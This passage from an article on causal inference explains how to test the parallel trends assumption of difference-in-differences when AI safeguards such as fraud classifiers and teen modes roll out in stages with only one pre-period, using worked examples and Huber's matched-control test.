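# Testing the parallel trends assumption without placebo periods in staged rollouts of AI safeguards

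## Staged rollouts and the assumption behind difference-in-differences

Companies that run AI systems often introduce a new safeguard in some regions or products before others. A safeguard here is any measure meant to reduce misuse, such as a classifier that blocks requests for help with fraud or an age check that moves teenagers into a more restricted version of a chatbot. While only some regions or products have the safeguard, this staged rollout gives the company, or an outside researcher with access to the data, a chance to find out whether it works.

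Difference-in-differences (DiD) is the standard method for estimating a safeguard's effect from a staged rollout. It takes the change in misuse in the group that received the safeguard and subtracts the change in the group that did not. The method dates from the 1840s, and *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) calls it the most common research design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. DiD relies on the parallel trends assumption, which holds that average misuse would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the safeguard. Researchers usually probe this assumption with data from several periods before the intervention, but a new AI product may have only one such period.

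### Why the simpler comparisons mislead

Suppose a company offers a chatbot in forty regions. In March it turns on a fraud classifier in the fifteen where fraud is worst, and it plans to add the other twenty-five later. It measures misuse in every region as the number of fraud-related conversations per 100,000, once in February and once in April.

| | February | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
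| Regions with the classifier from March | 50 | 44 | −6 |
| Regions still waiting | 30 | 36 | +6 |
| Gap | 20 | 8 | −12 |

A before-after comparison uses only the top row, so it estimates that the classifier reduced misuse by 6. But misuse rose by 6 in the regions that had no classifier, perhaps because a new scam was spreading, and it would probably have risen in the first fifteen regions too without the classifier. The before-after estimate is right only if misuse there would otherwise have stayed the same between February and April.

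In April, the regions with the classifier have 8 more fraud-related conversations per 100,000 than the regions without it, which makes the classifier look harmful. But this comparison ignores where the company chose to start. It would be fair if the company had picked the fifteen regions at random, or if the rollout order had been unrelated to misuse for some other reason.

DiD uses all four numbers. The first fifteen regions changed by −6 and the others by +6, so the estimate is −6 − 6 = −12. Equivalently, DiD assumes that without the classifier the first fifteen regions would have risen by 6 like the others, from 50 in February to 56 in April. Their actual April figure was 44, which is 12 lower.

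Real data can produce the same disagreement. Baker and colleagues work through the expansion of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which some states adopted in 2014 and others did not. In the average county of the expanding states, deaths per 100,000 adults aged 20 to 64 rose from 419.2 in 2013 to 428.5 in 2014. In the other states, they rose from 474.0 to 483.1. Comparing the expanding states before and after would suggest that the expansion caused about nine more deaths per 100,000, while comparing the two groups in 2014 would suggest that it prevented about 55. But the gap between the groups was about as wide in 2013, and the DiD estimate is only 0.1 deaths per 100,000.

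### What DiD estimates, and what it has to assume

The table does not show how much misuse the first fifteen regions would have had in April without the safeguard, which nobody can measure. Potential outcomes are a notation for such quantities. A unit is whatever the analyst measures, here a region. Let $t=0$ be the period before the safeguard and $t=1$ the period after, and let $D=1$ for units that receive the safeguard (the treated) and $D=0$ for those that do not (the untreated). Each unit has two potential outcomes in each period: $Y_t(1)$, its misuse if it gets the safeguard, and $Y_t(0)$, its misuse if it does not. Only one of the two happens, and this observed outcome is written $Y_t$.

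DiD aims at the effect on the treated, the average effect of the safeguard on the units that received it:

$$\text{Effect on the treated} = E[Y_1(1) - Y_1(0) \mid D=1].$$

Here $E[\,\cdot \mid D=1]$ means the average over treated units, so the definition covers only the safeguard's effect in the first fifteen regions. The classifier might have a larger or smaller effect in the twenty-five regions still waiting for it, where fraud is rarer.

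The DiD formula itself contains only observed averages:

$$\text{DiD} = \big(E[Y_1 \mid D=1] - E[Y_0 \mid D=1]\big) - \big(E[Y_1 \mid D=0] - E[Y_0 \mid D=0]\big).$$

Parallel trends, which some papers call common trends, connects the two:

$$E[Y_1(0) - Y_0(0) \mid D=1] = E[Y_1(0) - Y_0(0) \mid D=0].$$

Written out, this equation has four averages, three of which are in the data. The two on the right are the untreated units' average misuse before and after, and $E[Y_0(0) \mid D=1]$ is the treated units' average misuse before the safeguard. The fourth, $E[Y_1(0) \mid D=1]$, is what the treated units' average misuse would have been afterwards without the safeguard, so no dataset can contain it. In the example, it is the figure of 56, which the company obtained by assuming parallel trends.

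Difference-in-differences usually relies on two other assumptions besides parallel trends. No anticipation means the safeguard has no effect on misuse before it starts, which would fail if fraudsters read the announcement and hurried to finish their work. No interference means misuse in one unit does not depend on whether another unit has the safeguard, which would fail if blocked users disguised their location to appear in an unprotected region.

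With those in place, the cost of being wrong about parallel trends is easy to work out. The observed change among the treated is the effect of the safeguard plus the change that would have happened anyway. Subtracting the untreated units' change therefore leaves

$$\text{DiD} = \text{effect on the treated} + \big(E[Y_1(0) - Y_0(0) \mid D=1] - E[Y_1(0) - Y_0(0) \mid D=0]\big).$$

The term in large brackets is the difference between the trends the two groups would have had without the safeguard. The parallel trends assumption sets this difference to zero. If it is not zero, the estimate is biased by the full difference, and collecting data from more regions or conversations does not reduce that bias.

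Large differences in level between the groups are allowed. Huber (2024), in *On the testability of common trends in panel data without placebo periods*, points out that parallel trends is the same thing as a stable selection bias: whatever gap separates the groups without treatment, it has the same size before and after. In the example, a baseline gap of 20 in February has to remain a gap of 20 in April. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, give a simple model in which this happens:

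$$Y_{it}(0) = \alpha_i + \phi_t + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

Misuse in region $i$ is the sum of a lasting level $\alpha_i$, a shift $\phi_t$ that is the same for every region in period $t$, and a remainder $\varepsilon_{it}$ whose average must not depend on which regions get the safeguard. The company may pick its first regions for their high $\alpha_i$, because subtracting February's misuse from April's removes $\alpha_i$.

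The DiD estimate is biased when the company chooses which regions go first in response to something temporary. Suppose 5 of the 50 conversations in February were a temporary spike, and those regions went first because of it. Without the classifier, they would have dropped back to 45 and then risen by 6, like the other regions, to 51. The true effect is then 44 − 51 = −7, but DiD still gives −12.

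Baker and colleagues point out that when someone chooses to adopt a policy, the way the decision is made usually doesn't guarantee parallel trends, which is an assumption about how outcomes would have moved without the policy. A randomised trial, by contrast, makes its groups comparable by design. If the timing of a rollout were random, parallel trends would hold, but DiD would be unnecessary because more precise estimators exist for that case. Rollouts of AI safeguards tend to have reasons behind their order. When OpenAI began predicting the ages of ChatGPT users in January 2026, it scheduled the European Union for some weeks later "to account for regional requirements" (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). A legal reason for delay might be unrelated to how misuse is changing, or it might go along with differences in regulation or in the user base that make misuse change differently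 there. The announcement alone is not enough to tell which.

### Placebo tests need a second pre-period

Since the crucial average is missing, researchers look for the nearest thing they can check. The usual candidate is the past. Call a period of measurement before any unit in the comparison has the safeguard a pre-period. A placebo test is a DiD computed between two pre-periods, where the true effect is zero because the safeguard does not exist yet. With an additional earlier period $t=-1$, the quantity is

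$$\big(E[Y_0 \mid D=1] - E[Y_{-1} \mid D=1]\big) - \big(E[Y_0 \mid D=0] - E[Y_{-1} \mid D=0]\big).$$

Under no anticipation, every outcome in this expression is an outcome without the safeguard. If the expression differs from zero by more than sampling noise, the two groups' outcomes were already diverging or converging.

Suppose the company also has figures for December. If misuse was at 46 in the first fifteen regions and 26 in the rest, both groups rose by 4 between December and February, and the placebo estimate is zero, which is encouraging. If the first fifteen regions were at 40 instead, they rose by 10 while the others rose by 4, and the placebo estimate is +6. If that difference had continued into April, misuse in those regions would have risen by 12 without the classifier, to 62, and the effect would be −18 rather than −12. A placebo test can therefore reveal a problem and suggest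 the direction of the bias.

Parallel trends before treatment hint at parallel trends afterward only if the past resembles the period that matters. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods and an Application on the Minimum Wage*, call parallel trends "fundamentally untestable" for this reason. They can test a stronger assumption, that trends were parallel both before and after treatment. Roth and colleagues repeat an example in which the average heights of boys and girls rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge, though bar mitzvahs, which boys have at that age, don't cause the divergence.

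Researchers still value a long run of pre-periods. In the World Bank's *An Adversarial or “Long and Squiggly” Test of the Plausibility*, the economist David McKenzie prefers ten pre-periods to three because a difference in trends has had more chances to appear. He also prefers bumpy series to smooth ones, because almost any two growing quantities can look parallel for a while, but two groups that dip and recover together have responded alike to the same shocks.

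With a single pre-period, none of this is possible. The company has data only for February and April, which gives four averages, and the DiD estimate uses all four. One analyst might think misuse in the first fifteen regions would have risen by 6 without the classifier, while another might think it would have risen by 12. The first would conclude that the classifier lowered misuse by 12, and the second that it lowered misuse by 18. The table can't show which of them is right, because for any assumed trend, some effect would produce the same four averages. The February data show how far apart the groups were, but checking whether that gap was already changing would require data from a second date before the rollout.

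One option is to split February into four weeks and compare those. This gives four short pre-periods instead of one, and it may catch a fast divergence. But weekly counts are noisier than monthly ones, and four consecutive weeks show very little of how a product can change over a year.

A company with enormous logs can still have little history, often because the product is new. OpenAI began rolling out a stricter teen mode for ChatGPT on 18 August 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). Anyone evaluating a further safeguard inside that mode a month or two later would have had only those weeks of history.

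An established product can face a new kind of misuse. If a scam first appeared in January, the counts for the previous autumn are zero in every region. The groups' trends over that period are perfectly parallel and would pass any placebo test, but they provide no evidence of how fast the scam would have spread in each group once it existed.

Changes to a detector can also leave a company with too few comparable pre-periods, though this shortage is less visible. The measured misuse rate depends partly on the detector, and a better detector finds more misuse. OpenAI says that it continuously refines its age-prediction model as it learns which signals work, so monthly counts of accounts flagged as under 18 may not be comparable half a year apart. To get comparable numbers, a company has to run one fixed version of its detector in every region, both before and after the safeguard starts. If it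 built the detector for this rollout and ran it silently for a month beforehand, it has one pre-period. It could gain more by scoring older conversations with the same version, if it kept them and is still allowed to use them.

An evaluator in that position can report the DiD estimate and ask readers to assume parallel trends, or look for another kind of evidence. Even one pre-period includes a misuse figure for every unit, not just two group averages. Huber's test uses that variation by comparing untreated units that resemble the treated ones with untreated units as a whole. Can one earlier period, or a few, support the parallel trends assumption?

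## Choosing the units, the misuse measure and the scale

To run Huber's test, an evaluator needs units with and without the safeguard and a misuse figure for each unit that means the same thing in both periods. The evaluator must also decide whether to compare absolute or percentage changes. A bad choice on any of these can violate the parallel trends assumption, even if the company picked its first regions for harmless reasons. The rollout schedule comes first because it determines which units can serve as controls and for how long.

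### Recent staged rollouts

In December 2025 the gaming platform Roblox began requiring users in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands to complete an age check before they could chat. Roblox's *Safety Snapshot* (2025) set early January as the date for all other regions with chat, and gave no reason for the order. The checks govern chat between people rather than with an AI model, but the schedule is close to a textbook staged rollout because, for about a month, only those three countries had the requirement.

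The treated and untreated countries were less distinct than the schedule suggests. Roblox had opened voluntary checks to all users in November, and 21.4 million people had completed one by the time the requirement began, so some users in the untreated countries had passed a check too. Take-up was also partial in the first three countries, where PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox rolls out mandatory facial age checks for in-game chat worldwide* reports that more than 50% of daily active users had completed the check by January. Comparing countries therefore estimates the effect of requiring the check, which combines the effects on users who passed it and users who lost access to chat. Comparing people who passed with people who didn't would be worse, since anyone planning to misuse chat has a reason to avoid the check. Roblox also counts more than 145 safety enhancements in 2025, and the estimate would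 include the effects of any that reached the first three countries before the others in those weeks.

The window was even shorter for ChatGPT for Teens, the stricter mode that OpenAI began rolling out on 18 August 2026. OpenAI expected full availability in Australia on 8 September, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026). Australian teenagers could therefore serve as controls for at most three weeks, or less if some of them got the new mode earlier.

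They would also be an unusual control group, because in those weeks many teenagers in the United States and Europe go back to school after the summer, while Australian schools are in the middle of a term. Homework questions, late-night use and related behaviour would change differently in the two groups even without a safeguard. Australia had also brought in age-assurance rules for AI chatbots that March. A week before the rules took effect, Reuters surveyed 50 AI platforms and found that nine had introduced or announced age assurance, while another 11 had blanket content filters or planned to block Australians, according to Biometric Update's *Australia expands age checks to AI chatbots, app stores, porn sites*. ChatGPT was among the services that had already started, so an evaluator who took the legal deadline as the start of treatment would count some treated weeks as pre-period.

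Safeguards often reach Europe later, as OpenAI's age prediction did, which makes Europe a possible control group. New features often reach Europe later too. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list Computer History, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's activity in other Mac apps. It launched on 13 August outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and reached them a week later. If a safeguard and several features are all late in the same countries, DiD estimates their combined effect.

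Meta has staged its rollouts by language. In October 2025 it began limiting its AI's replies to teenagers in English in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia, using limits inspired by film ratings for ages 13 and over. *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) set out the same order for planned controls over teenagers' use of AI characters, the chatbot personas on Meta's apps. In January 2026, however, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide while it built a new version. A DiD estimate for those controls could not cover the suspension period, because teenagers in both groups would be unable to talk to AI characters. A separate tool, which shows parents the topics their teenagers discuss with Meta's assistant, was released in stages. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) lists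 the same four countries plus Brazil, with the rest of the world to follow within weeks.

Users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had made sexualised pictures of real people with it. In January 2026, xAI stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This block applied to all users. The company blocked the generation of such pictures from scratch only in jurisdictions where they are illegal, according to a statement carried by DW. The editing block left no untreated region for comparison, so DiD across countries can estimate only the effect of the generation block. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok altogether, according to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, so they provide no later data for that comparison.

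An earlier Grok restriction varied by product rather than by country. According to TechSpot's *X has blocked Grok editing images real people*, it stopped free users from editing pictures by replying publicly to the Grok account, but left editing available on X's desktop site and in its phone app, and did not affect the standalone Grok app. The unrestricted products make poor controls because a blocked user could have switched to one of them within a minute.

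### What the published figures measure

OpenAI promises to "measure and publish what we are learning" about ChatGPT for Teens. At launch, it pointed to new evaluations in its system cards, the documents that describe a model's capabilities and risks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), these evaluations test how its models respond to difficult prompts about self-harm, eating disorders, violence and similar subjects. They can show that a model behaves better on the test prompts, but not how often teenagers in a given country encounter harmful content, or whether that frequency changed in August. Roblox's numbers measure how many people completed the check.

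Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has a measure that doesn't depend on any company's detector. It surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 between 2 February and 4 March 2026, about when the country's chatbot rules arrived. Of these children, 78% had used an AI assistant and 8% an AI companion, according to The Educator's *AI assistants now used by 4 in 5 Australian children*. But these figures measure use rather than misuse, and they cover one country at one time. A repeat survey of different children would show how the national average had moved, but not how any one child's behaviour had changed.

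None of these figures gives a misuse rate for each group in each period, let alone for each unit. An evaluator would probably have to get those rates from the company's logs.

### Accounts, regions or something in between

In the fraud example, the company started with the regions where fraud was worst, so every treated region had at least as much fraud in February as any untreated one. A test based on matched controls needs untreated units whose pre-period misuse is similar to that of the treated units. If the units are regions, the test won't work, because only a few untreated regions near the cutoff are similar enough.

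Accounts overlap far more than regions do in their levels of misuse. For example, some accounts in both low-fraud and high-fraud regions had three fraud-related conversations in February. There are also many more accounts than regions, which makes close matches possible. The test follows the same units from one period to the next, which a company can usually do with accounts.

An individual account's count is very noisy, though. At 50 fraud-related conversations per 100,000, someone who has 60 conversations a month would average 0.03 fraudulent ones. Nearly every account therefore has a February count of zero, including those of occasional fraudsters who had no such conversations that month as well as people who would never commit fraud. Matching on that count does little more than separate the heavy misusers from everyone else. A reasonable compromise is to group accounts that share a region,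 language, subscription plan and age band, and to use each group's misuse rate. The company should form the groups from February data and keep them fixed, so that the safeguard can't change which accounts are in each group.

More accounts do not mean more independent evidence about regional trends, because one local event can affect many accounts at once. If Australia is the only control country, a scam that spreads there could distort the control trend, and data from ten million Australian accounts would measure that trend precisely without showing that it was unusual. The standard errors have to allow for correlation between accounts in the same region, but there is no good way to estimate that correlation from a single control region.

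Account-level treatment can depend on past behaviour. ChatGPT's age prediction may use the general topics of a person's conversations and the times of day they are active, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. An updated prediction can move an account into the teen mode after months in the adult one, and a user who verifies that they are 18 or older leaves the teen mode. If an evaluator counts an account as treated whenever the teen mode is on, a burst of late-night conversations in one month could affect both the account's treatment and its later misuse. It is safer to take all accounts that one fixed version of the age model classified as under 18 in July, and define treatment by country. Later moves in and out of the teen mode then count as part of the rollout's effect.

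Accounts also disappear when users close them or move to another country, or when companies ban them, sometimes because of the safeguard under study. Suppose each group has 1,000 accounts, of which 20 make ten fraud attempts a month and the rest make none. Average misuse is 0.20 attempts per account a month. The new classifier helps the company ban ten of the 20 offenders in the treated group, but all ten open new accounts and continue attempting fraud at the same rate.

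An evaluator who keeps only accounts that exist in both months now has 990 treated accounts with 100 attempts between them, or about 0.10 each. The untreated accounts still average 0.20. Using DiD, the evaluator would conclude that the safeguard halved misuse, even though the number of attempts hasn't changed.

Keeping the banned accounts in the data with a count of zero doesn't fix this, because their owners are still committing fraud. The company could link new accounts to old ones through payment details or devices, if privacy law allows it. It can also check the account-level result against regional totals, which are too coarse for the matching but include a returning fraudster's attempts from any account. In this example the treated group's total is 200 attempts in both months, so a large gap between the two measures would expose the problem.

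The opposite error can occur if an age check annoys harmless users into leaving while determined misusers stay, because misuse per remaining account then rises even though nobody behaves worse. The evaluator should therefore fix the list of accounts before the safeguard starts and report how many from each group are missing at the end. Someone who has left the product should be counted as zero, because they no longer misuse it. If the evaluator can't tell who left and who came back under another name, they can compute the effect twice, once with zeros for the missing accounts and once assuming that those accounts' misuse continued at its old rate.

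### When the safeguard changes the count

New safeguards often come with better detection, so the recorded misuse rate can rise while actual misuse falls. For example, if actual misuse in the treated regions falls from 10 to 6 per 1,000 conversations while the share the company detects rises from 50% to 90%, recorded misuse rises from 5 to 5.4 per 1,000.

| Treated regions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
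| True misuse per 1,000 | 10 | 6 |
| Share detected | 50% | 90% |
| Recorded misuse per 1,000 | 5.0 | 5.4 |

If the untreated regions stay at 10 and keep the old detector, they record 5.0 in both periods. DiD then gives +0.4, so the safeguard looks slightly harmful although it prevented 4 cases per 1,000.

If the company scores all the logs with the old detector, measured misuse in the treated regions falls from 5.0 to 3.0 and the estimate is −2. This is half the true effect because the detector misses half the misuse, but the sign and the 40% fall are correct.

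A frozen detector can still catch a larger share of misuse in some places than in others. This matters in cases like Meta's English-first rollouts. If a detector catches 80% of misuse in English and 40% in other languages, and true misuse would have risen by 5 per 1,000 everywhere without the safeguard, then recorded misuse would have risen by 4 per 1,000 in the English-speaking regions and by 2 in the others. Recorded misuse would not have parallel trends even though true misuse does, and DiD would understate the safeguard's benefit by 2 recorded cases per 1,000.

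Safeguards also change how users behave. If a classifier blocks obvious requests for help with fraud, people will word them less obviously, and a frozen detector trained on last year's wording will miss more of them. Suppose the detector caught 50% of misuse in the treated regions before the rollout and catches 30% afterwards. If true misuse stays at 10 per 1,000, the recorded rate falls from 5 to 3, which looks like a 40% reduction in misuse. A safeguard that ends a conversation at the first suspicious message can have a similar effect, because it leaves the detector less text to analyze.

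To find out, reviewers can read a random sample of conversations from each group and period without being told which is which. This takes a lot of reading when misuse is rare. At 10 cases per 1,000 conversations, a sample of 2,000 contains about 20. Reviewers can read more of the conversations that the detector rates as suspicious and weight the results to compensate, but they still need to read a good number that it rates as harmless, since those will include any misuse that evaded detection. The results give a detection rate for each group and period. Removing false alarms from the recorded misuse and dividing by that rate corrects the count. The final estimate should include any uncertainty in the detection rates.

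The company also has to decide whether a blocked request counts as misuse. If it does, someone who rephrases a refused request four times may be counted as making five attempts instead of one. The company can avoid this by counting only requests that produced harmful help, which is usually closer to what the safeguard is meant to prevent. It could also count the people who made at least one attempt.

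The choice of denominator can also distort the comparison. In August 2026, shortly before ChatGPT for Teens launched, OpenAI changed the default model for Free and Go users and planned to give them unlimited text chats from the following week. If these users respond by having twice as many harmless conversations, misuse per conversation halves while misuse per account stays the same. Countries with more Free and Go users would then see a bigger drop in misuse per conversation. Misuse per account is the better measure in that case, but it would rise with the extra use if the additional conversations included misuse.

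### Levels or logarithms

Even with good units and a sound count, the evaluator must choose a scale. In the fraud example, misuse in the untreated regions rose from 30 to 36 per 100,000 conversations, an increase of 6, or 20%. The treated regions started at 50. Without the classifier, they would have reached 56 if the trends were parallel in absolute terms, or 60 if they were parallel in percentage terms.

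| Assumption about the treated regions | April without the classifier | April observed | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same absolute rise (levels) | 56 | 44 | −12 |
| Same percentage rise (logarithms) | 60 | 44 | −16 |

Taking logarithms turns equal percentage changes into equal differences. Going from 30 to 36 adds 0.18 to the natural logarithm, and so does going from 50 to 60, but going from 50 to 56 adds only 0.11. Since the groups start at different levels and misuse is changing, trends that are parallel on one scale can't be parallel on the other. (The table treats the regions within each group as identical. When they differ, the average of their logarithms isn't the logarithm of their average, so the exact numbers change, but the conflict usually remains.)

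Here the estimates on both scales imply that the classifier helped. If April's figure had been 58 instead of 44, the estimate would have been +2 in levels and −2 under the percentage assumption.

Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, work out when the choice of scale makes no difference. Let $F_{d,t}(y)$ be the share of units in group $d$ whose misuse in period $t$ would be at or below $y$ without the safeguard. Parallel trends hold on every scale that keeps the units in the same order if, and only if,

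$$F_{1,1}(y) - F_{1,0}(y) = F_{0,1}(y) - F_{0,0}(y) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

In words, the share of units at or below any given level of misuse would have changed by the same number of percentage points in both groups. Subtracting 1 from every value at or below some threshold, and leaving the rest unchanged, gives a new scale that ranks the units in the same order. If parallel trends hold on both this scale and the original, subtracting one equation from the other gives the condition at that threshold. The threshold could have been anywhere, so the condition is necessary at every level of misuse.

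The condition is demanding. Roth and Sant'Anna show that it requires the distributions to have the form

$$F_{d,t}(y) = q\,G_t(y) + (1-q)\,H_d(y),$$

where $q$ is a share between 0 and 1, $G_t$ can change over time but is the same for both groups, and $H_d$ can differ between the groups but not over time. If $q=1$, the groups have the same distribution in each period, as they would if the company had randomised the rollout. If $q=0$, misuse doesn't change over time. Anything in between combines the two. That could happen if the same share of accounts in every region took up a new scam in the same way, while all the others kept to stable local habits.

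Their numerical example has two such halves: younger workers, whose earnings depend only on the period, and older workers, whose earnings depend only on the group. Average earnings rise from 22.65 to 33.12 in the comparison group and from 51.10 to 61.57 in the treated group, an increase of 10.47 in both. Average log earnings rise by 0.50 in both. So parallel trends can hold on both scales even when the groups start far apart, but only in a rather special population. Roth and colleagues expect most DiD studies won't meet the condition. A yes-or-no outcome is an exception, because its average determines its whole distribution.

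The data can also show that the condition is false. The condition implies that, without the safeguard, the share of treated units in each range of misuse would have equaled their earlier share plus the change in the untreated units' share. If this sum is negative for any range, the condition is false. Suppose 40% of the untreated regions had fewer than 20 fraud-related conversations per 100,000 in February, and only 20% did in April. If 13% of the treated regions were in that range in February, the implied share for April is 13 + 20 − 40 = −7%, which is impossible. Parallel trends might still hold in levels or in logarithms, but they can't hold on every scale, so the evaluator has to argue for a particular one.

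Roth and Sant'Anna apply this check to US minimum wages, comparing states that raised theirs with states that did not. With 2007 as the pre-period and 2015 as the later period, the predicted share of people earning between about $5 and $7 an hour is negative, and the test rejects the condition (p < 0.001). With 2010 as the pre-period, the test does not reject it (p = 0.29). They warn that the second result doesn't establish that scale is irrelevant. With few regions, the check may miss a real problem, because a slightly negative prediction could easily be noise.

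The check needs only one pre-period, which makes it useful for a new product. A longer history wouldn't settle the choice of scale. Roth and Sant'Anna point out that trends can be parallel on several scales before treatment but not on all of them afterwards. For example, if misuse hardly changed in either group last autumn, its trends were parallel in both levels and logarithms. The two scales would give different results only once a new scam arrived.

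How the misuse spreads is the better guide. If fraudsters recruit others or share working prompts, new cases will tend to be proportional to existing ones, which favours logarithms. If an outside campaign sends about the same number of attempts to every region, levels make more sense. Logarithms also help when detection differs by language. A detector that always catches 80% of misuse in one group and 40% in the other shifts each group's logarithm by a constant, which drops out when the evaluator subtracts the earlier period. But zero has no logarithm, so they can't be used for most individual accounts, which have no misuse. Adding 1 to every count is a common fix, but the estimate then depends on whether the company counts by the week or by the month. Using groups of accounts large enough to have some misuse in every period avoids the problem. The evaluator should choose the scale before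 seeing the April figures, since otherwise they could pick whichever of −12 and −16 they liked better.

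## Comparing matched controls with all controls

After choosing the units, the misuse measure and the scale, the evaluator reweights the untreated units so that their pre-period misuse has the same distribution as the treated units'. These reweighted units are the matched controls. The evaluator then compares their average change in misuse with that of all untreated units. If the two changes differ by more than sampling noise, the test rejects.

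### The two steps by hand

Suppose a company sells software developers access to its AI model, and in March it turns on a misuse filter for some of their accounts. Each account sends many thousands of requests a month, enough to estimate its misuse rate separately. The same detector measures each account's flags per 1,000 requests in February and April. For simplicity, suppose every account had one of two rates in February.

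| Type of account | Flags per 1,000 in February | Share of untreated accounts | Share of treated accounts | Average change among untreated accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low misuse | 10 | 80% | 40% | +4 |
| High misuse | 50 | 20% | 60% | −6 |

The untreated accounts averaged 18 flags in February and the treated accounts 34, so the baseline gap is 16.

For step 1, the evaluator gives each low-misuse untreated account a weight of 40/80 = 0.5 and each high-misuse one a weight of 60/20 = 3. If there are 1,000 untreated accounts, the 800 low-misuse accounts count as 400 and the 200 high-misuse accounts count as 600. The matched controls therefore average 34 flags in February, like the treated accounts. The group still contains the same 1,000 accounts, but the 200 high-misuse ones now carry 60% of the weight, so the result depends heavily on them.

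For step 2, the evaluator averages the changes with and without the weights:

- All untreated accounts: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−6) = +2.
- Matched controls: 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × (−6) = −2.

The test statistic, theta, is the matched controls' average change minus the untreated group's average change. Here it is −2 − 2 = −4.

When misuse takes many values, the weights come from the propensity score, the probability that a unit is treated given its observed characteristics. The only characteristic here is February misuse. If there are also 1,000 treated accounts, 600 of the 800 high-misuse accounts are treated, so their propensity score is 0.75. The odds are 0.75/0.25 = 3, which is the weight from step 1. For low-misuse accounts the score is 400/1,200, or one third, and the odds are 0.5. (With groups of unequal size, the odds have to be rescaled by a constant.)

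In symbols, let $c(y)$ be the average change among untreated units that started at misuse level $y$:

$$c(y) = E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid Y_0 = y, D=0].$$

Theta averages this function over the treated units' starting levels, then over the untreated units' starting levels, and takes the difference:

$$\theta = E[c(Y_0) \mid D=1] - E[c(Y_0) \mid D=0].$$

This formula doesn't use the treated accounts' later misuse, so an evaluator can run the test and decide what to do about the result before looking at their April outcomes.

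### Why matched controls can stand in for the treated

Nobody can observe how misuse in the treated accounts would have changed without the filter. The matched controls had the same February misuse and did not get the filter, so Huber uses their change as a substitute. If the substitute is good, misuse in the treated accounts would have fallen by 2 without the filter. Misuse across all untreated accounts rose by 2, so the parallel trends assumption would be off by 4.

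Whether the substitute is good depends on why accounts differ. In Huber's simplest model, an account's misuse without treatment is a level common to all accounts in that period plus a lasting trait of the account, $Y_t(0) = \alpha_t + U$, and the trait also determines who gets treated. Two accounts with the same February misuse therefore have the same trait, so each matched control has the same misuse that some treated account would have had without treatment. Without treatment, all accounts would also change by the same amount, $\alpha_1 - \alpha_0$, so parallel trends hold and theta is zero.

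Actual February figures also reflect luck and passing events, so two accounts with the same figure may have quite different habits. Theta can therefore differ from zero even when parallel trends hold. Huber acknowledged this in the first version of the paper, describing the tested condition as sufficient for DiD but stronger than necessary.

### The data it takes

The test needs panel data, which follow the same units from one period to the next. This is because theta uses $c(y)$, which links each unit's change to its own starting point. DiD uses only group averages, so it can be estimated with separate samples from each period.

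Suppose the company had drawn separate samples of untreated accounts in February and April. In February 80% had 10 flags and 20% had 50, and in April 80% had 14 and 20% had 44. These figures fit the example, where every low account rose by 4 and every high account fell by 6. They would also fit if half the high accounts had dropped to 14 and one in eight low accounts had jumped to 44. Low accounts would then have changed by +7.75 on average and high accounts by −21. The average change across all untreated accounts would still be +2, but the matched controls would have fallen by 9.5 on average, making theta −11.5 rather than −4.

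The second requirement is overlap, which means that every level of pre-period misuse found among treated units must also be found among some untreated units. If a few treated accounts had 90 flags in February and no untreated account had more than 50, no weighting of the untreated accounts could reproduce them. The evaluator could drop those treated accounts, but the test and the effect estimate would then cover only the remaining ones. Untreated accounts at levels where no account is treated aren't a problem, because they get a weight of zero.

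The test also requires the groups' average misuse to differ at baseline, which the evaluator can check directly in the February data. Huber assumes such a difference throughout. Without it, the matched controls may be no different from the untreated group as a whole.

### Theta is the difference between two estimates

Suppose flags on the treated accounts fell by 9, from 34 in February to 25 in April, while flags on the untreated accounts rose by 2. The DiD estimate is then −9 − 2 = −11.

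Lagged-outcome adjustment uses the same data to compare treated and untreated units that had the same pre-period outcome. It assumes unconfoundedness, meaning that among accounts with the same past misuse (and the same values of any covariates), treatment is unrelated to what misuse would have been without it. The matched controls ended at 32 flags and the treated accounts at 25, so the estimated effect is −7 flags.

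The estimates differ by −11 − (−7) = −4, which is theta. This is no accident of the numbers. Among untreated units that started at $y$, average later misuse is $y + c(y)$. Lagged-outcome adjustment therefore estimates

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Lagged} &= E[Y_1 \mid D=1] - E[Y_0 + c(Y_0) \mid D=1] \\
&= E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid D=1] - E[c(Y_0) \mid D=1].
\end{aligned}$$

DiD subtracts the untreated group's overall change instead:

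$$\text{DiD} = E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid D=1] - E[c(Y_0) \mid D=0].$$

The treated units' own change is the same in both lines, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

$$\text{DiD} - \text{Lagged} = E[c(Y_0) \mid D=1] - E[c(Y_0) \mid D=0] = \theta.$$

The proof uses neither parallel trends nor unconfoundedness. Theta is the difference between the two estimates, regardless of what the safeguard did or which estimate is closer to the truth.

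Before the test was developed, Ding and Li (2019) proved the identity in *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment* to work out which of the two estimates would be larger. They recommended reporting both estimates because an analyst usually can't tell which assumption is true.

### From a test of parallel trends to a joint test

Huber adapted the procedure from earlier work with Kueck on testing instruments, variables that are supposed to affect an outcome only by way of the treatment. In the DiD version, the pre-period outcome takes the place of the instrument and the change over time takes the place of the outcome. The April 2024 paper presented the result as a test of common (that is, parallel) trends. Its testable condition is

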